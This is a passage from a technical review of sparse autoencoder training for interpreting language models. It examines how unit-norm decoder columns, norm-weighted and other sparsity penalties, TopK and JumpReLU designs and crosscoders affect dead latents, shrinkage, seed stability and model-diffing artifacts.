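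More recently, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that the constraint made little difference. It studies autoencoders that choose latents by the angle between the input and the encoder row, ignoring the input's length. In one family of these, the paper applies the unit-norm constraint to the encoder rows, the decoder columns, both or neither, and tests each version with and without a final step that rescales the reconstruction to the input's length. With rescaling, all four versions explained between 55.0 and 55.8 per cent of the variance and had no dead latents. Without it, about 89 per cent of latents died and the explained variance fell to between 8 and 14 per cent.

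Unlike the other designs, this one can isolate the effect of column length. But the final rescaling makes the overall length of the columns irrelevant, so the constraint has little effect in this experiment. The method of testing each setting with the others both on and off can still be reused.

### Weight penalties and three kinds of feature quality

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, asked whether a penalty on the weights makes dictionaries more reproducible. They first trained autoencoders with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, the decoder's columns could have any length, and the encoder and decoder started independently. In the other, the columns had length one, and the encoder started as the decoder's transpose. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

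The table gives two measures of agreement between seeds. A latent has a match if its decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some column in the other dictionary. It is strictly shared if its encoder row and decoder column both pair with those of the same latent in the other dictionary, with similarities above 0.7. The last two rows use a penalty on the squared weights.

| Columns and initialisation | Weight penalty | Latents with a match | Strictly shared, among living latents |
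|---|---|---|---|
| Free, independent | none | 3.6% | 0% |
| Unit-norm, transpose | none | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Free, independent | squared weights | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Unit-norm, transpose | squared weights | 42.9% | 22.5% |

Unit-norm columns and transpose initialisation together raised the share of latents with a match from under 4 per cent to 48 per cent. The table doesn't separate their effects, and Rajamanoharan's reply and SAEBench both credit transpose initialisation with benefits of its own. The free columns are also a weak baseline. They were trained with a plain L1 penalty on the activations, not weighted by column length, so nothing in the first row stopped the autoencoder from exploiting the scale ambiguity. The weight penalty in the third row stops this, because a very long column has a large sum of squares.

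In their experiments on Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook varied only the weight penalty and kept unit-norm columns and transpose initialisation throughout. Because the column lengths are fixed, the penalty acts only on the encoder. These experiments therefore do not test the length rule, but they show how far different measures of quality can diverge.

Seed consistency improved most. In TopK autoencoders, fewer than 2 per cent of live latents were strictly shared between seeds without the weight penalty, compared with about 35 per cent with it. Unit-norm columns and a good initialisation are evidently not enough to make a dictionary reproducible.

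The penalty made features more reproducible, but many latents collapsed. In one dictionary, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained, a loss of about 90 per cent. Such a high share of dead latents would normally count against a training method. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small dictionary without the penalty to check.

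*Steering* means adding a latent's decoder column to the model's activations while the model writes, to see whether the text changes in the expected way. A language model judged the results. The success rate rose from 6.3 per cent (57 of 900 samples) to 13.0 per cent (72 of 555) with the penalised dictionary. The second sample is smaller because 115 of the 300 latents drawn from that dictionary had no valid explanation, so Jedryszek and Crook did not steer with them. If steering with those latents had always failed, the rate would have been 8.0 per cent (72 of 900), and the gain would be small enough to be due to chance.

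Automated interpretability scores hardly changed among latents with valid explanations. Their correlation with the latents' ability to steer the model rose from 0.06 to 0.14 but remained weak.

The weight penalty had no apparent effect on interpretability scores but greatly increased the number of dead latents, so either measure alone would have been misleading. The effect of column length on "feature quality" may be just as hard to summarize in one number. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that comparisons record decoder lengths and treat reconstruction, sparsity, meaning and the effect on the language model as separate outcomes. No experiment on column length has yet done all of this.

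### The missing comparison on ReLU autoencoders

The widely used open training library *dictionary learning* includes both recipes, so anyone can run them with the same data and code. Its documentation describes a standard trainer based on the October 2023 recipe, and the library later added a trainer for the April 2024 recipe.

SAEBench used this library to train more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, but its ReLU type follows the April recipe, and Karvonen and colleagues list no October version. Their set-up would otherwise have been ideal for comparing the two recipes, because they trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order and ran the same eight tests on each. The autoencoders had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

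Comparing the benchmark's ReLU autoencoders with its other types is not a controlled test of the two schemes. Jedryszek and Crook describe unit-norm columns as a default in SAEBench's implementations, and they trained their TopK autoencoders that way. If norm-weighted ReLU autoencoders do worse than unit-norm TopK ones, the activation function is a far more likely reason than column length.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues report that transpose initialisation was important for avoiding dead latents, which agrees with Rajamanoharan's experience and is another reason not to credit the penalty with the whole April improvement. They also found that better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably lead to better results on practical tests. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstruct slightly worse than other types but separate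 concepts much better. Anthropic chose the norm-weighted penalty because it lowered the loss, but a lower loss is not enough to predict how the penalty affects results on these tests.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Karvonen, in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, estimates that training six autoencoders with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, for 200 million tokens, costs about $1.20. A useful design would cross the two length rules with two starting functions, because initial column length is the main confounder in the Gemma 2 9B test:

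| | Small starting reconstruction | Large starting reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-norm constraint | columns 1, encoder rows 0.01 | columns 1, encoder rows 1 |
| Norm-weighted penalty | columns 0.1, encoder rows 0.1 | columns 1, encoder rows 1 |

Within each column of the table, the two autoencoders compute the same function at the start of training. Every run would use transposed directions, the same rise in λ and no resampling. Training each autoencoder in the table at six values of λ with three random seeds would produce 72 autoencoders and cost about $14.

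Anthropic warns in its Transformer Circuits Thread that losses at different values of λ are not comparable, but the losses of the two schemes can be compared at the same λ because the schemes have been proved equivalent. Counting dead latents over a billion tokens and running SAEBench on all 72 autoencoders would show whether any difference in loss comes with fewer dead latents or better features.

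## Evidence from dictionaries that replaced the L1 penalty

Several groups have trained autoencoders that keep unit-norm decoder columns but drop the plain L1 penalty. If the unit-norm constraint alone were enough to kill latents, these dictionaries should have many dead latents. They also show whether shrinkage disappears when the penalty is replaced but column lengths stay fixed.

### TopK with unit-norm columns

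A *TopK* autoencoder enforces sparsity through its activation function. The encoder computes a number for each latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, and the loss is just the squared error, with no λ to tune. For a single active latent and a concept of size 10, the loss is (10 − u)², which is smallest when the contribution u is the full 10.

Latents can still die from competition alone, because one that never reaches the top k receives no gradient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries of about two million latents on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Without any countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents died. These runs had no L1 penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause of dead latents.

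Two countermeasures did most of the work of keeping latents alive. One was transpose initialisation. The other was an extra loss term called *AuxK*, which works as follows:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for a long stretch, typically ten million tokens.
2. Compute the residual x − x̂ that the active latents leave behind.
3. Take the flagged latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct the residual.
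4. Add the squared error of that reconstruction to the loss, with a small weight, typically 1/32.

AuxK serves the same purpose as ghost grads without the exponential or the forced output length, and it adds only about 10 per cent to the computation. With both countermeasures, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in a dictionary trained on GPT-4 were dead.

Gao and colleagues kept the decoder columns in these TopK runs at length one by rescaling them after every training step and removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column, as in the October 2023 recipe. The constraint was in force both when 90 per cent of latents died and when 7 per cent did, so it can't explain the difference. A very large dictionary can evidently keep most of its latents alive under this constraint. Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, trained with the norm-weighted penalty, lost about 65 per cent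 of its latents, but that run used a different language model and no auxiliary loss, so the comparison doesn't show that the constraint is better than the penalty.

The same paper trained L1 autoencoders as baselines. Those on GPT-2 small followed the October 2023 recipe, with resampling. Those on GPT-4 used the norm-weighted penalty, a gradually increasing L1 coefficient and no resampling. The baselines generally had few dead latents, no more than the TopK dictionaries. Both recipes can apparently work, but they can't be compared directly because the language models and the treatment of dead latents also differed.

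Gao and colleagues also did not find the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues saw. AuxK may be part of the reason, since it acts on latents that fire less than about once in ten million tokens, but unit-norm columns are not enough to produce the cluster.

To measure shrinkage, they used the same frozen-decoder test as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* and got the same result. The activations that gave the best reconstruction were larger on average than the encoder's for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK autoencoders. TopK therefore removed the shrinkage while every decoder column kept unit norm. Correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types, which fits the earlier finding that an L1 penalty also worsens the encoder and decoder directions.

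### Column length in TopK selection

TopK has no sparsity penalty that training could lower by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns, so normalising the columns is optional. Column length still matters because TopK ranks latents by activation, not by the size of their contribution to the reconstruction.

Suppose k = 1 and there are two latents. The first has an activation of 4 and a decoder column of length 0.5, so it would contribute a vector of length 2. The second has an activation of 3 and a decoder column of length 1, so it would contribute a vector of length 3. TopK keeps the first because its activation is larger. If the columns are perpendicular and the input is exactly the sum of the two contributions, keeping the first latent leaves a squared error of 9, while keeping the second would leave 4.

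Fixing every column at length one prevents this because it makes activation and contribution equal. Ranking latents by f_i‖d_i‖ also prevents it and lets the lengths vary. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) rank latents this way in 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They found dead latents rarely a problem even without an auxiliary loss, though they also lowered k gradually over the first tenth of training. As in the equivalence proof, rescaling each latent to a unit-norm column preserves its contribution, and therefore its place in the ranking, so the two methods have the same best solutions.

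If decoder columns are free and latents are ranked by activation alone, every unit-norm TopK autoencoder is still allowed, so the lowest possible error can't be higher than with unit-norm columns. Yet when Gao and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, the unit-norm version reached a slightly lower error. The constraint must have helped training, since it can't have improved the optimum. This is one of the few direct tests of the unit-norm constraint, but nobody has run the same test against free columns ranked by contribution.

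### Penalising the number of active latents

A *JumpReLU* autoencoder learns a threshold θ for each latent. If the encoder's output z for that latent is above θ, the activation is z. Otherwise it is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty of λ times the number of active latents, which is the count that L0 averages.

The example of a concept of size 10 and λ = 5 shows why a count doesn't shrink anything:

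| Contribution | Squared error | Loss with L1 penalty | Loss with count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7.5 | 6.25 | 43.75 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 5 |

Under the count penalty, an active latent adds 5 to the loss whatever its size, so once it is on, its best contribution is the full 10. Switching it on lowers the loss when the squared size of the concept exceeds λ, which here means a size above about 2.2. The penalty therefore removes smaller concepts but doesn't shrink larger ones.

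The sparsity penalty doesn't depend on the length of the decoder columns. Rescaling a latent together with its threshold leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the penalty needs neither a unit-norm constraint nor weighting by column length.

Ordinary gradient descent can't train the thresholds, because a tiny change in θ usually switches no latents on or off and so leaves the count unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a substitute gradient, known as a straight-through estimator, when z lies within a narrow window around θ. Averaged over many inputs, it estimates how the expected loss would change if the threshold moved. Raising θ switches off latents that only just fired, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but removes its contribution to the reconstruction. In the one-latent example, the two effects balance when the contribution is √λ, the same cut-off as in the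 calculation above.

In this design, the penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder rows and decoder columns get gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the penalty cannot shrink a latent's encoder weights before the latent has learned a useful direction. That may be why these autoencoders kept most latents alive without resampling, even though their decoder columns had unit norm.

Because the window has a fixed width of 0.001, column length still affects training, though not the loss. A value of z that exceeds the threshold by 0.0004 falls inside the window and produces a gradient for the threshold. If the latent is scaled up tenfold, the same input exceeds the threshold by 0.004 and produces no such gradient. A latent with a short column and large activations should therefore get fewer threshold updates. The practical effect seems small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later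 trained JumpReLU autoencoders without the unit-norm constraint and got the same trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, though they had not fully explored the consequences.

As a side effect of removing the penalty on activation size, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contained more latents that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated dictionaries did. The very frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable. Even the least sparse dictionaries had fewer than 80 of these high-frequency latents out of about 131,000.

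### The tanh penalty

Anthropic had already run into frequent latents in February 2024, when it tried to cure shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty on each activation f with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

For weak activations this behaves like an L1 penalty with coefficient A, and for strong ones it levels off at A/B. With A = 5 and B = 1, the slope is 4.95 at an activation of 0.1, about 2.1 at 1, and practically zero at 10. The penalty therefore pushes weakly active latents towards zero almost as strongly as L1 would, but barely shrinks strongly active ones.

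The new penalty recovered more of the language model's performance at equal L0, often by a wide margin, so a team looking only at sparsity and reconstruction would have adopted it. But the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10 per cent of tokens. It varied A and B over a wide range and tried small changes to the architecture, but could not fix the problem and set the method aside.

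One possible explanation is that penalizing strong activations limits the number of very frequent latents. A latent that fires strongly on a tenth of all tokens gets a large penalty under L1 and a much smaller one under a penalty that levels off. The later JumpReLU and TopK results fit this explanation, since neither method penalizes activation size. The Gated autoencoders fit it too, since they penalize the size of the gate value and have fewer very frequent latents. But Anthropic pointed out a problem with the simplest version of the explanation: if only the total penalty on a latent mattered, a strong enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent latents, and it did not.

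The February formula contains no column length, so like plain L1 it needs a unit-norm constraint to work. In its January 2025 recipe Anthropic moved the length inside the function, and the penalty became

λ Σ tanh(c f_i‖d_i‖)

with c = 4. Because Anthropic scales its data so that the average input has length √n, this is close to a count. A contribution of 0.5 already incurs 96 per cent of the maximum charge, and an average input with 4,096 entries has length 64.

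The same recipe uses JumpReLU activations, and its pre-act loss penalizes an inactive latent by the amount it falls below the threshold, again multiplied by ‖d_i‖. The loss therefore still includes column length after the L1 term is removed, for the same reason as before. Two months later, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used the same form of penalty on dictionaries of up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of these latents writes to several layers, so the penalty uses the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated.

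The January description gives no figures on frequent latents, so it is unclear whether the revised penalty avoids the problem that stopped the first version. An outside test was encouraging on other points. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that Google DeepMind's version needed about two billion tokens to train and that its L0 barely responded to the penalty for the first billion, whereas L0 in Anthropic's version responded as readily as in an L1 autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's version also beat BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the total number of active latents per batch, at classifying text from a few latents when L0 was high.

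We can't attribute this to the column lengths, because Anthropic's version also differs from DeepMind's in its penalty, its starting values and its treatment of inactive latents. It also uses the substitute gradient to train every parameter, not just the thresholds.

### Elastic-net penalties and dead latents

Recent work on other penalties shows how widely the share of dead latents can vary under a single length rule. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rescaled the decoder columns after each step for every method they tested, and used no resampling or auxiliary loss. They compared TopK with their own *adaptive elastic-net* autoencoder:

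| Language model and dictionary | L0, about | Dead: TopK | Dead: elastic net | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
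| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

With unit-norm columns throughout, the share of dead latents ranges from about 1 to 88 per cent and depends heavily on the language model, dictionary size, sparsity level and penalty. The elastic net usually kept more latents alive but always explained less of the variance, so having fewer dead latents did not make a dictionary more accurate. The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because TopK is normally trained with AuxK.

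The elastic-net loss for one input is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i f_i + λ₂ Σ f_i²

The weight w_i depends on a running average of the latent's activation. It falls as low as 0.01 for latents that are active often and strongly, and rises as high as 10 for latents that hardly ever fire. For a single latent and a concept of size a, the best contribution is

(a − w λ₁) / (1 + 2λ₂)

With w = 0.01, the shrinkage from the L1 term is a hundredth of its usual size. With λ₂ = 0.0001, the squared term removes another 0.02 per cent. Shrinkage should nearly vanish for the most active latents and remain for the others.

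The measurements on Pythia-70M roughly agree. Plain L1 shrank activations by up to about a quarter at an L0 of about 22. At an L0 of about 128, the elastic net, which reweights the L1 penalty, still left more shrinkage than TopK, which removes it. They scored 0.876 and 0.954 respectively on the paper's shrinkage measure, where higher means less shrinkage.

It is less clear why the elastic net keeps latents alive. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of the dictionary to a heavier penalty on highly active latents, but their formula puts the heavier penalty on rarely active ones, up to ten times the ordinary amount. That ought to kill rarely active latents, which is why the team delays the weights early in training. The squared term may be responsible, since it favours spreading a contribution over several similar latents, but the results don't settle this.

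### Cosine scores and the scale of the reconstruction

*Size Doesn't Matter* changes how the encoder scores latents. An ordinary encoder scores latent i by e_i · x, the dot product of its encoder row and the input, which doubles when the input doubles in length. A *cosine-scored* autoencoder uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on a learned power of the input's length. The score grows with length as usual if the power is one, and length has no effect if it is zero. The learned power was about 0.26 when all latents shared a single power.

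Unit-norm constraints made almost no difference across four versions of the variant that restores the input's length after decoding. The paper's main experiment keeps decoder columns at unit norm and uses AuxK. It trains dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B for 500 million tokens. Neither the standard nor the cosine-scored dictionary had any dead latents, and both explained about 77 per cent of the variance. But a classifier limited to the single best latent for a labelled concept was 66.7 per cent accurate with the standard dictionary and 81.3 per cent accurate with the best cosine-scored one. Changing the encoder's score therefore raised this measure of feature quality by almost 15 points under the same decoder constraint.

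In one of the paper's failed designs, the score was a plain cosine with no learned scale, and 97 per cent of latents died. The unit-norm constraint may have contributed here. Leaving biases aside, each activation was at most 1 and about 80 latents were active per token, so with columns of length one the reconstruction could be no longer than about 80. Inputs at the deepest layer tested had an average length of about 407. Longer columns could have made up the difference. However, 88.5 per cent of latents still died in a closely related design with columns of unconstrained length, although that run lasted only five million tokens and may have been too short for the columns to grow. Neither of Anthropic's recipes has this limit, because an ordinary encoder can produce activations of any size.

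Starting with too large a scale was worse. At one layer of Mistral-7B, where inputs had a length of only 6.3, the default starting scale made the activations about ten times too large, and every latent died. Matching the starting scale to the inputs fixed the collapse, with the unit-norm columns unchanged. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder that starts too small still gets gradients and can grow, whereas one that starts too large kills its latents and then has no gradient to help it recover. This supports the suspicion that an oversized first reconstruction killed latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and in the unit-norm Gated runs on Gemma 2 9B, though the encoder here is a different kind and nobody has tested the idea on those dictionaries.

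Another collapse occurred when the cosine-scored design let its encoder rows vary in length. Latents whose rows happened to grow took most of the places in the ranking, and the rest stopped receiving gradients. More than 90 per cent of the latents died at each of three layers.

### Stability across random seeds

Replacing L1 also affects whether a dictionary is reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained several types of autoencoder on GPT-2 with different random seeds. All had 16,384 latents, and training rescaled the decoder columns to length one and removed the part of each column's gradient parallel to the column. In the table, a latent is stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain a column whose cosine similarity to its own is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do.

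| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At similar sparsity, TopK and JumpReLU reconstruct better than the L1 autoencoder, but far fewer of their latents reappear across runs. Better reconstruction explains only part of this difference. Stability does fall as L0 rises within both the L1 and TopK types, but TopK with 32 active latents explains about as much variance as L1 with 91, and its latents are still less stable. The L1 penalty shrinks activations, but it also seems to make different runs learn more of the same directions.

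The first row also limits how many latents could have died before learning anything. Such a latent would keep a nearly random decoder column, and a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost never has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with another column, so the latent would count as unstable. At most about 0.3 per cent of the latents in that row's dictionary can be of this kind, even though it combined unit-norm columns with a plain L1 penalty. However, the dictionary was small and its training included an auxiliary loss for dead latents similar to AuxK, so the same pairing could still do badly at a million latents or without the auxiliary loss.

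## Evidence from dictionaries shared across layers or models

When a latent has a single decoder column, the column's length carries no information. A *crosscoder* gives each latent several columns, one for each layer or model that it reconstructs. Rescaling a latent cannot change the relative lengths of these columns, and researchers use them as evidence of what fine-tuning changed in a language model. In a crosscoder, the choice of norm-weighted penalty changes the solution itself, as well as how training reaches it.

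### One activation, several columns

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design at Anthropic. For two models A and B, a crosscoder takes in both activation vectors and computes one activation per latent:

f_i = ReLU(e_iᴬ · xᴬ + e_iᴮ · xᴮ + b_i)

It then reconstructs each model's vector with that model's own columns:

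x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σ f_i d_iᴬ,  x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σ f_i d_iᴮ

In a crosscoder trained on two models, A and B, each latent has a decoder column for each model. If only model A uses a concept, the latent's column for B should have a length near zero. The *relative decoder norm* measures this as ‖d_iᴮ‖ / (‖d_iᴬ‖ + ‖d_iᴮ‖), which is 0 for a latent exclusive to A, 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both, and 1 for one exclusive to B. A crosscoder for several layers of one model works the same way, with a decoder column for each layer.

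Fixing every column at length one would erase this information. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 3 in model A and 0.4 in model B, and λ = 1. With both columns at length one, a latent's activation equals the length of its contribution to each model, and the loss with a plain L1 penalty is lowest when that length is 1.45 in both. A latent also could not be exclusive to A, because it would add an equally long vector to B's reconstruction.

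Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: those shared by both models, those exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those exclusive to the base model. Each exclusive group contained between four and five thousand latents. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable.

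The measure also depends on the scale of the data. If one model's activations are larger throughout, its decoder columns will be longer even for concepts that both models use equally. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training their cross-layer crosscoder, so that every layer counted about equally in the loss.

### Summed and joined column lengths

With two columns per latent, there are two natural ways to extend the norm-weighted penalty. Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths, which gives the *summed penalty*:

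λ Σ f_i (‖d_iᴬ‖ + ‖d_iᴮ‖)

The alternative concatenates the two columns and uses the norm of the resulting vector, √(‖d_iᴬ‖² + ‖d_iᴮ‖²). The April 2024 recipe would give this *joined penalty* for an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two concatenated activation vectors.

Lindsey and colleagues added the lengths for two reasons. First, this keeps the loss comparable with the total loss of separate autoencoders. A latent that contributes a vector of length 1 to each of 18 layers incurs a summed penalty of 18λ, as 18 separate latents would. Its joined penalty is only about 4.2λ, so under that penalty a crosscoder could lower its loss just by spreading latents across layers. Second, they found that training with the summed penalty produced a mix of shared and model-specific latents, while training with the joined penalty tended to produce only shared ones.

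The joined penalty does give a better trade-off between squared error and the number of latents active across the whole model, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest using it when neither of their two reasons for not using it matters. Ameisen and colleagues later used the joined length in their dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The example with contributions of 3 and 0.4 shows how the two penalties treat a weak column. Fix the latent's activation at 1, so that each column's length equals its contribution, and call the lengths u and v. The loss under the summed penalty is

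(3 − u)² + (0.4 − v)² + u + v

The two models can be solved independently. The penalty shortens each column by up to λ/2 = 0.5, as it would a single column, so u falls from 3 to 2.5. The column for B starts at only 0.4, so v falls to zero. Under the joined penalty, the last two terms become √(u² + v²). The pair (3, 0.4) has length 3.03, and the penalty shortens it by 0.5 without changing its direction, which multiplies both numbers by 0.835.

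| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Summed penalty | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joined penalty | 2.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Each column at length one, plain L1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.50 |

The summed penalty makes a shared latent look exclusive to A. The joined penalty shrinks the latent by a similar amount but keeps the ratio.

In a real crosscoder, the activation varies between inputs while the columns stay the same. With the activations held fixed, setting the derivative for B's column to zero shows that its best length is zero whenever the average contribution B needs, weighted by activation, is at most λ/2. For example, if a latent fires equally strongly on a set of inputs, and its concept contributes 0.8 in B on half of them and is absent from B on the rest, the average is 0.4. With λ = 1, B's column also disappears.

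### Two ways for a shared concept to look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two artifacts of the summed penalty. The one in the example, called *Complete Shrinkage*, occurs when the penalty forces a column to zero even though the model uses the concept. The missing contribution becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

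The other, *Latent Decoupling*, leaves no such error. Other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, so the latent that represents it in the chat model looks exclusive to that model. Suppose one shared latent has an activation of 2 and two decoder columns of length 1. Its summed penalty is 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ. Two separate latents with the same activation, one for each model, give the same reconstructions and a total penalty of 2λ + 2λ = 4λ, so the summed penalty does not favor sharing. The joined penalty is about 2.8λ for the shared latent and 4λ for the separate pair.

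When a concept's activity only partly overlaps between the models, a limited dictionary can even favour the misleading solution. Suppose the concept is active in both models on some inputs, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two latents, one covering all of the concept's activity in the chat model and the other all of its activity in the base model, can achieve the same error and summed penalty, which frees a latent for something else.

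In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a related pattern in synthetic data. When they generated shared concepts that were rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. They had also seen similar numbers of exclusive latents in real models, and suspected this was at least partly because shared concepts were active at different times in the two models.

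### How many exclusive latents were false

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer. They called a latent *chat-only* if its base column was at most a fifth as long as its chat column. The latent in the example would count as exclusive under either penalty, because its true ratio is already 0.13. Shrinkage can still move a latent from above the cut-off to below it. True contributions of 3 and 0.9 have a ratio of 0.3, but the summed penalty reduces them to 2.5 and 0.4, which have a ratio of 0.16.

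To test the chat-only latents, they developed *Latent Scaling*, which builds on Wright and Sharkey's repair for shrunken autoencoders:

1. Take the latent's activations and its chat column, and find the multiple of their product that best fits the base model's data.
2. Find the best multiple for the chat model's data in the same way.
3. Divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near zero means that the concept belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally.

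They run this on two kinds of data. For the *error ratio*, they subtract every other latent's contribution from the activations and fit what remains, which reveals Complete Shrinkage. For the *reconstruction ratio*, they fit the crosscoder's own reconstructions, which reveals Latent Decoupling. In the example, the error ratio would compare 0.4 with 3 and recover the true ratio of 0.13, even though the column for B has shrunk to zero.

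They trained one crosscoder with the summed L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, both with about 100 active latents per token, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its scaling ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
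| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In nearly every case, at least half of the L1 latents that looked exclusive were false positives, and after narrow fine-tuning almost all were. BatchTopK had no false positives in the last two rows, but this is weak evidence in its favor because it found no exclusive latents there.

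Decoupling probably explains most of the false latents on Gemma. The error ratios of the chat-only latents were at most about 0.5, so Complete Shrinkage alone could hardly push a latent past 0.6. Shrinkage matters more under a stricter test. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5, and most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test.

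A direct search for decoupled twins found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose columns had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 per cent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which fits the case of partial overlap. One-to-one twins can account for only a small part of the 2,132 false latents, so in most cases several base latents together must reconstruct the concept.

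Minder and colleagues found the same artifacts in a smaller L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained independently by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) in *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents were chat-only, but these had even higher error ratios, and about 18 per cent of them had reconstruction ratios within the range typical of shared latents.

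### What BatchTopK training changed

BatchTopK removes the penalty on column length. It still ranks latents by their activation times the summed length of their columns, but nothing pulls a selected latent's weaker column towards zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so on inputs where a concept is active in both models, a shared latent takes up one place instead of the two needed for separate latents.

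Ranking latents by the joined length instead of the summed length did not produce more truly chat-specific latents. The summed length therefore distorts the comparison when the loss penalizes it, but apparently not when it is only used to rank latents for selection.

The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity penalty. The L1 columns started at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK columns at length 1, which Minder and colleagues found crucial for convergence. The BatchTopK crosscoder also used an auxiliary loss for dead latents and explained about three percentage points more of the variance. The experiment therefore shows that the BatchTopK setup as a whole gives more trustworthy column lengths than the L1 setup, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

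A causal test on Gemma shows what the L1 crosscoder got wrong. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With either crosscoder, using all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of a reply, so both captured the difference between the models equally well.

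They then took the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder that ranked as most chat-specific by column length, and compared the upper and lower halves of that ranking. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower half 6 per cent. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower. But when they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half came close to matching BatchTopK, so the L1 dictionary did contain useful latents that column length had failed to identify.

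The L1 latents least affected by the two artifacts scored about as well as BatchTopK latents on automated interpretability, while the most affected scored much lower. This may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues had difficulty interpreting the exclusive latents for Claude 3 Sonnet.

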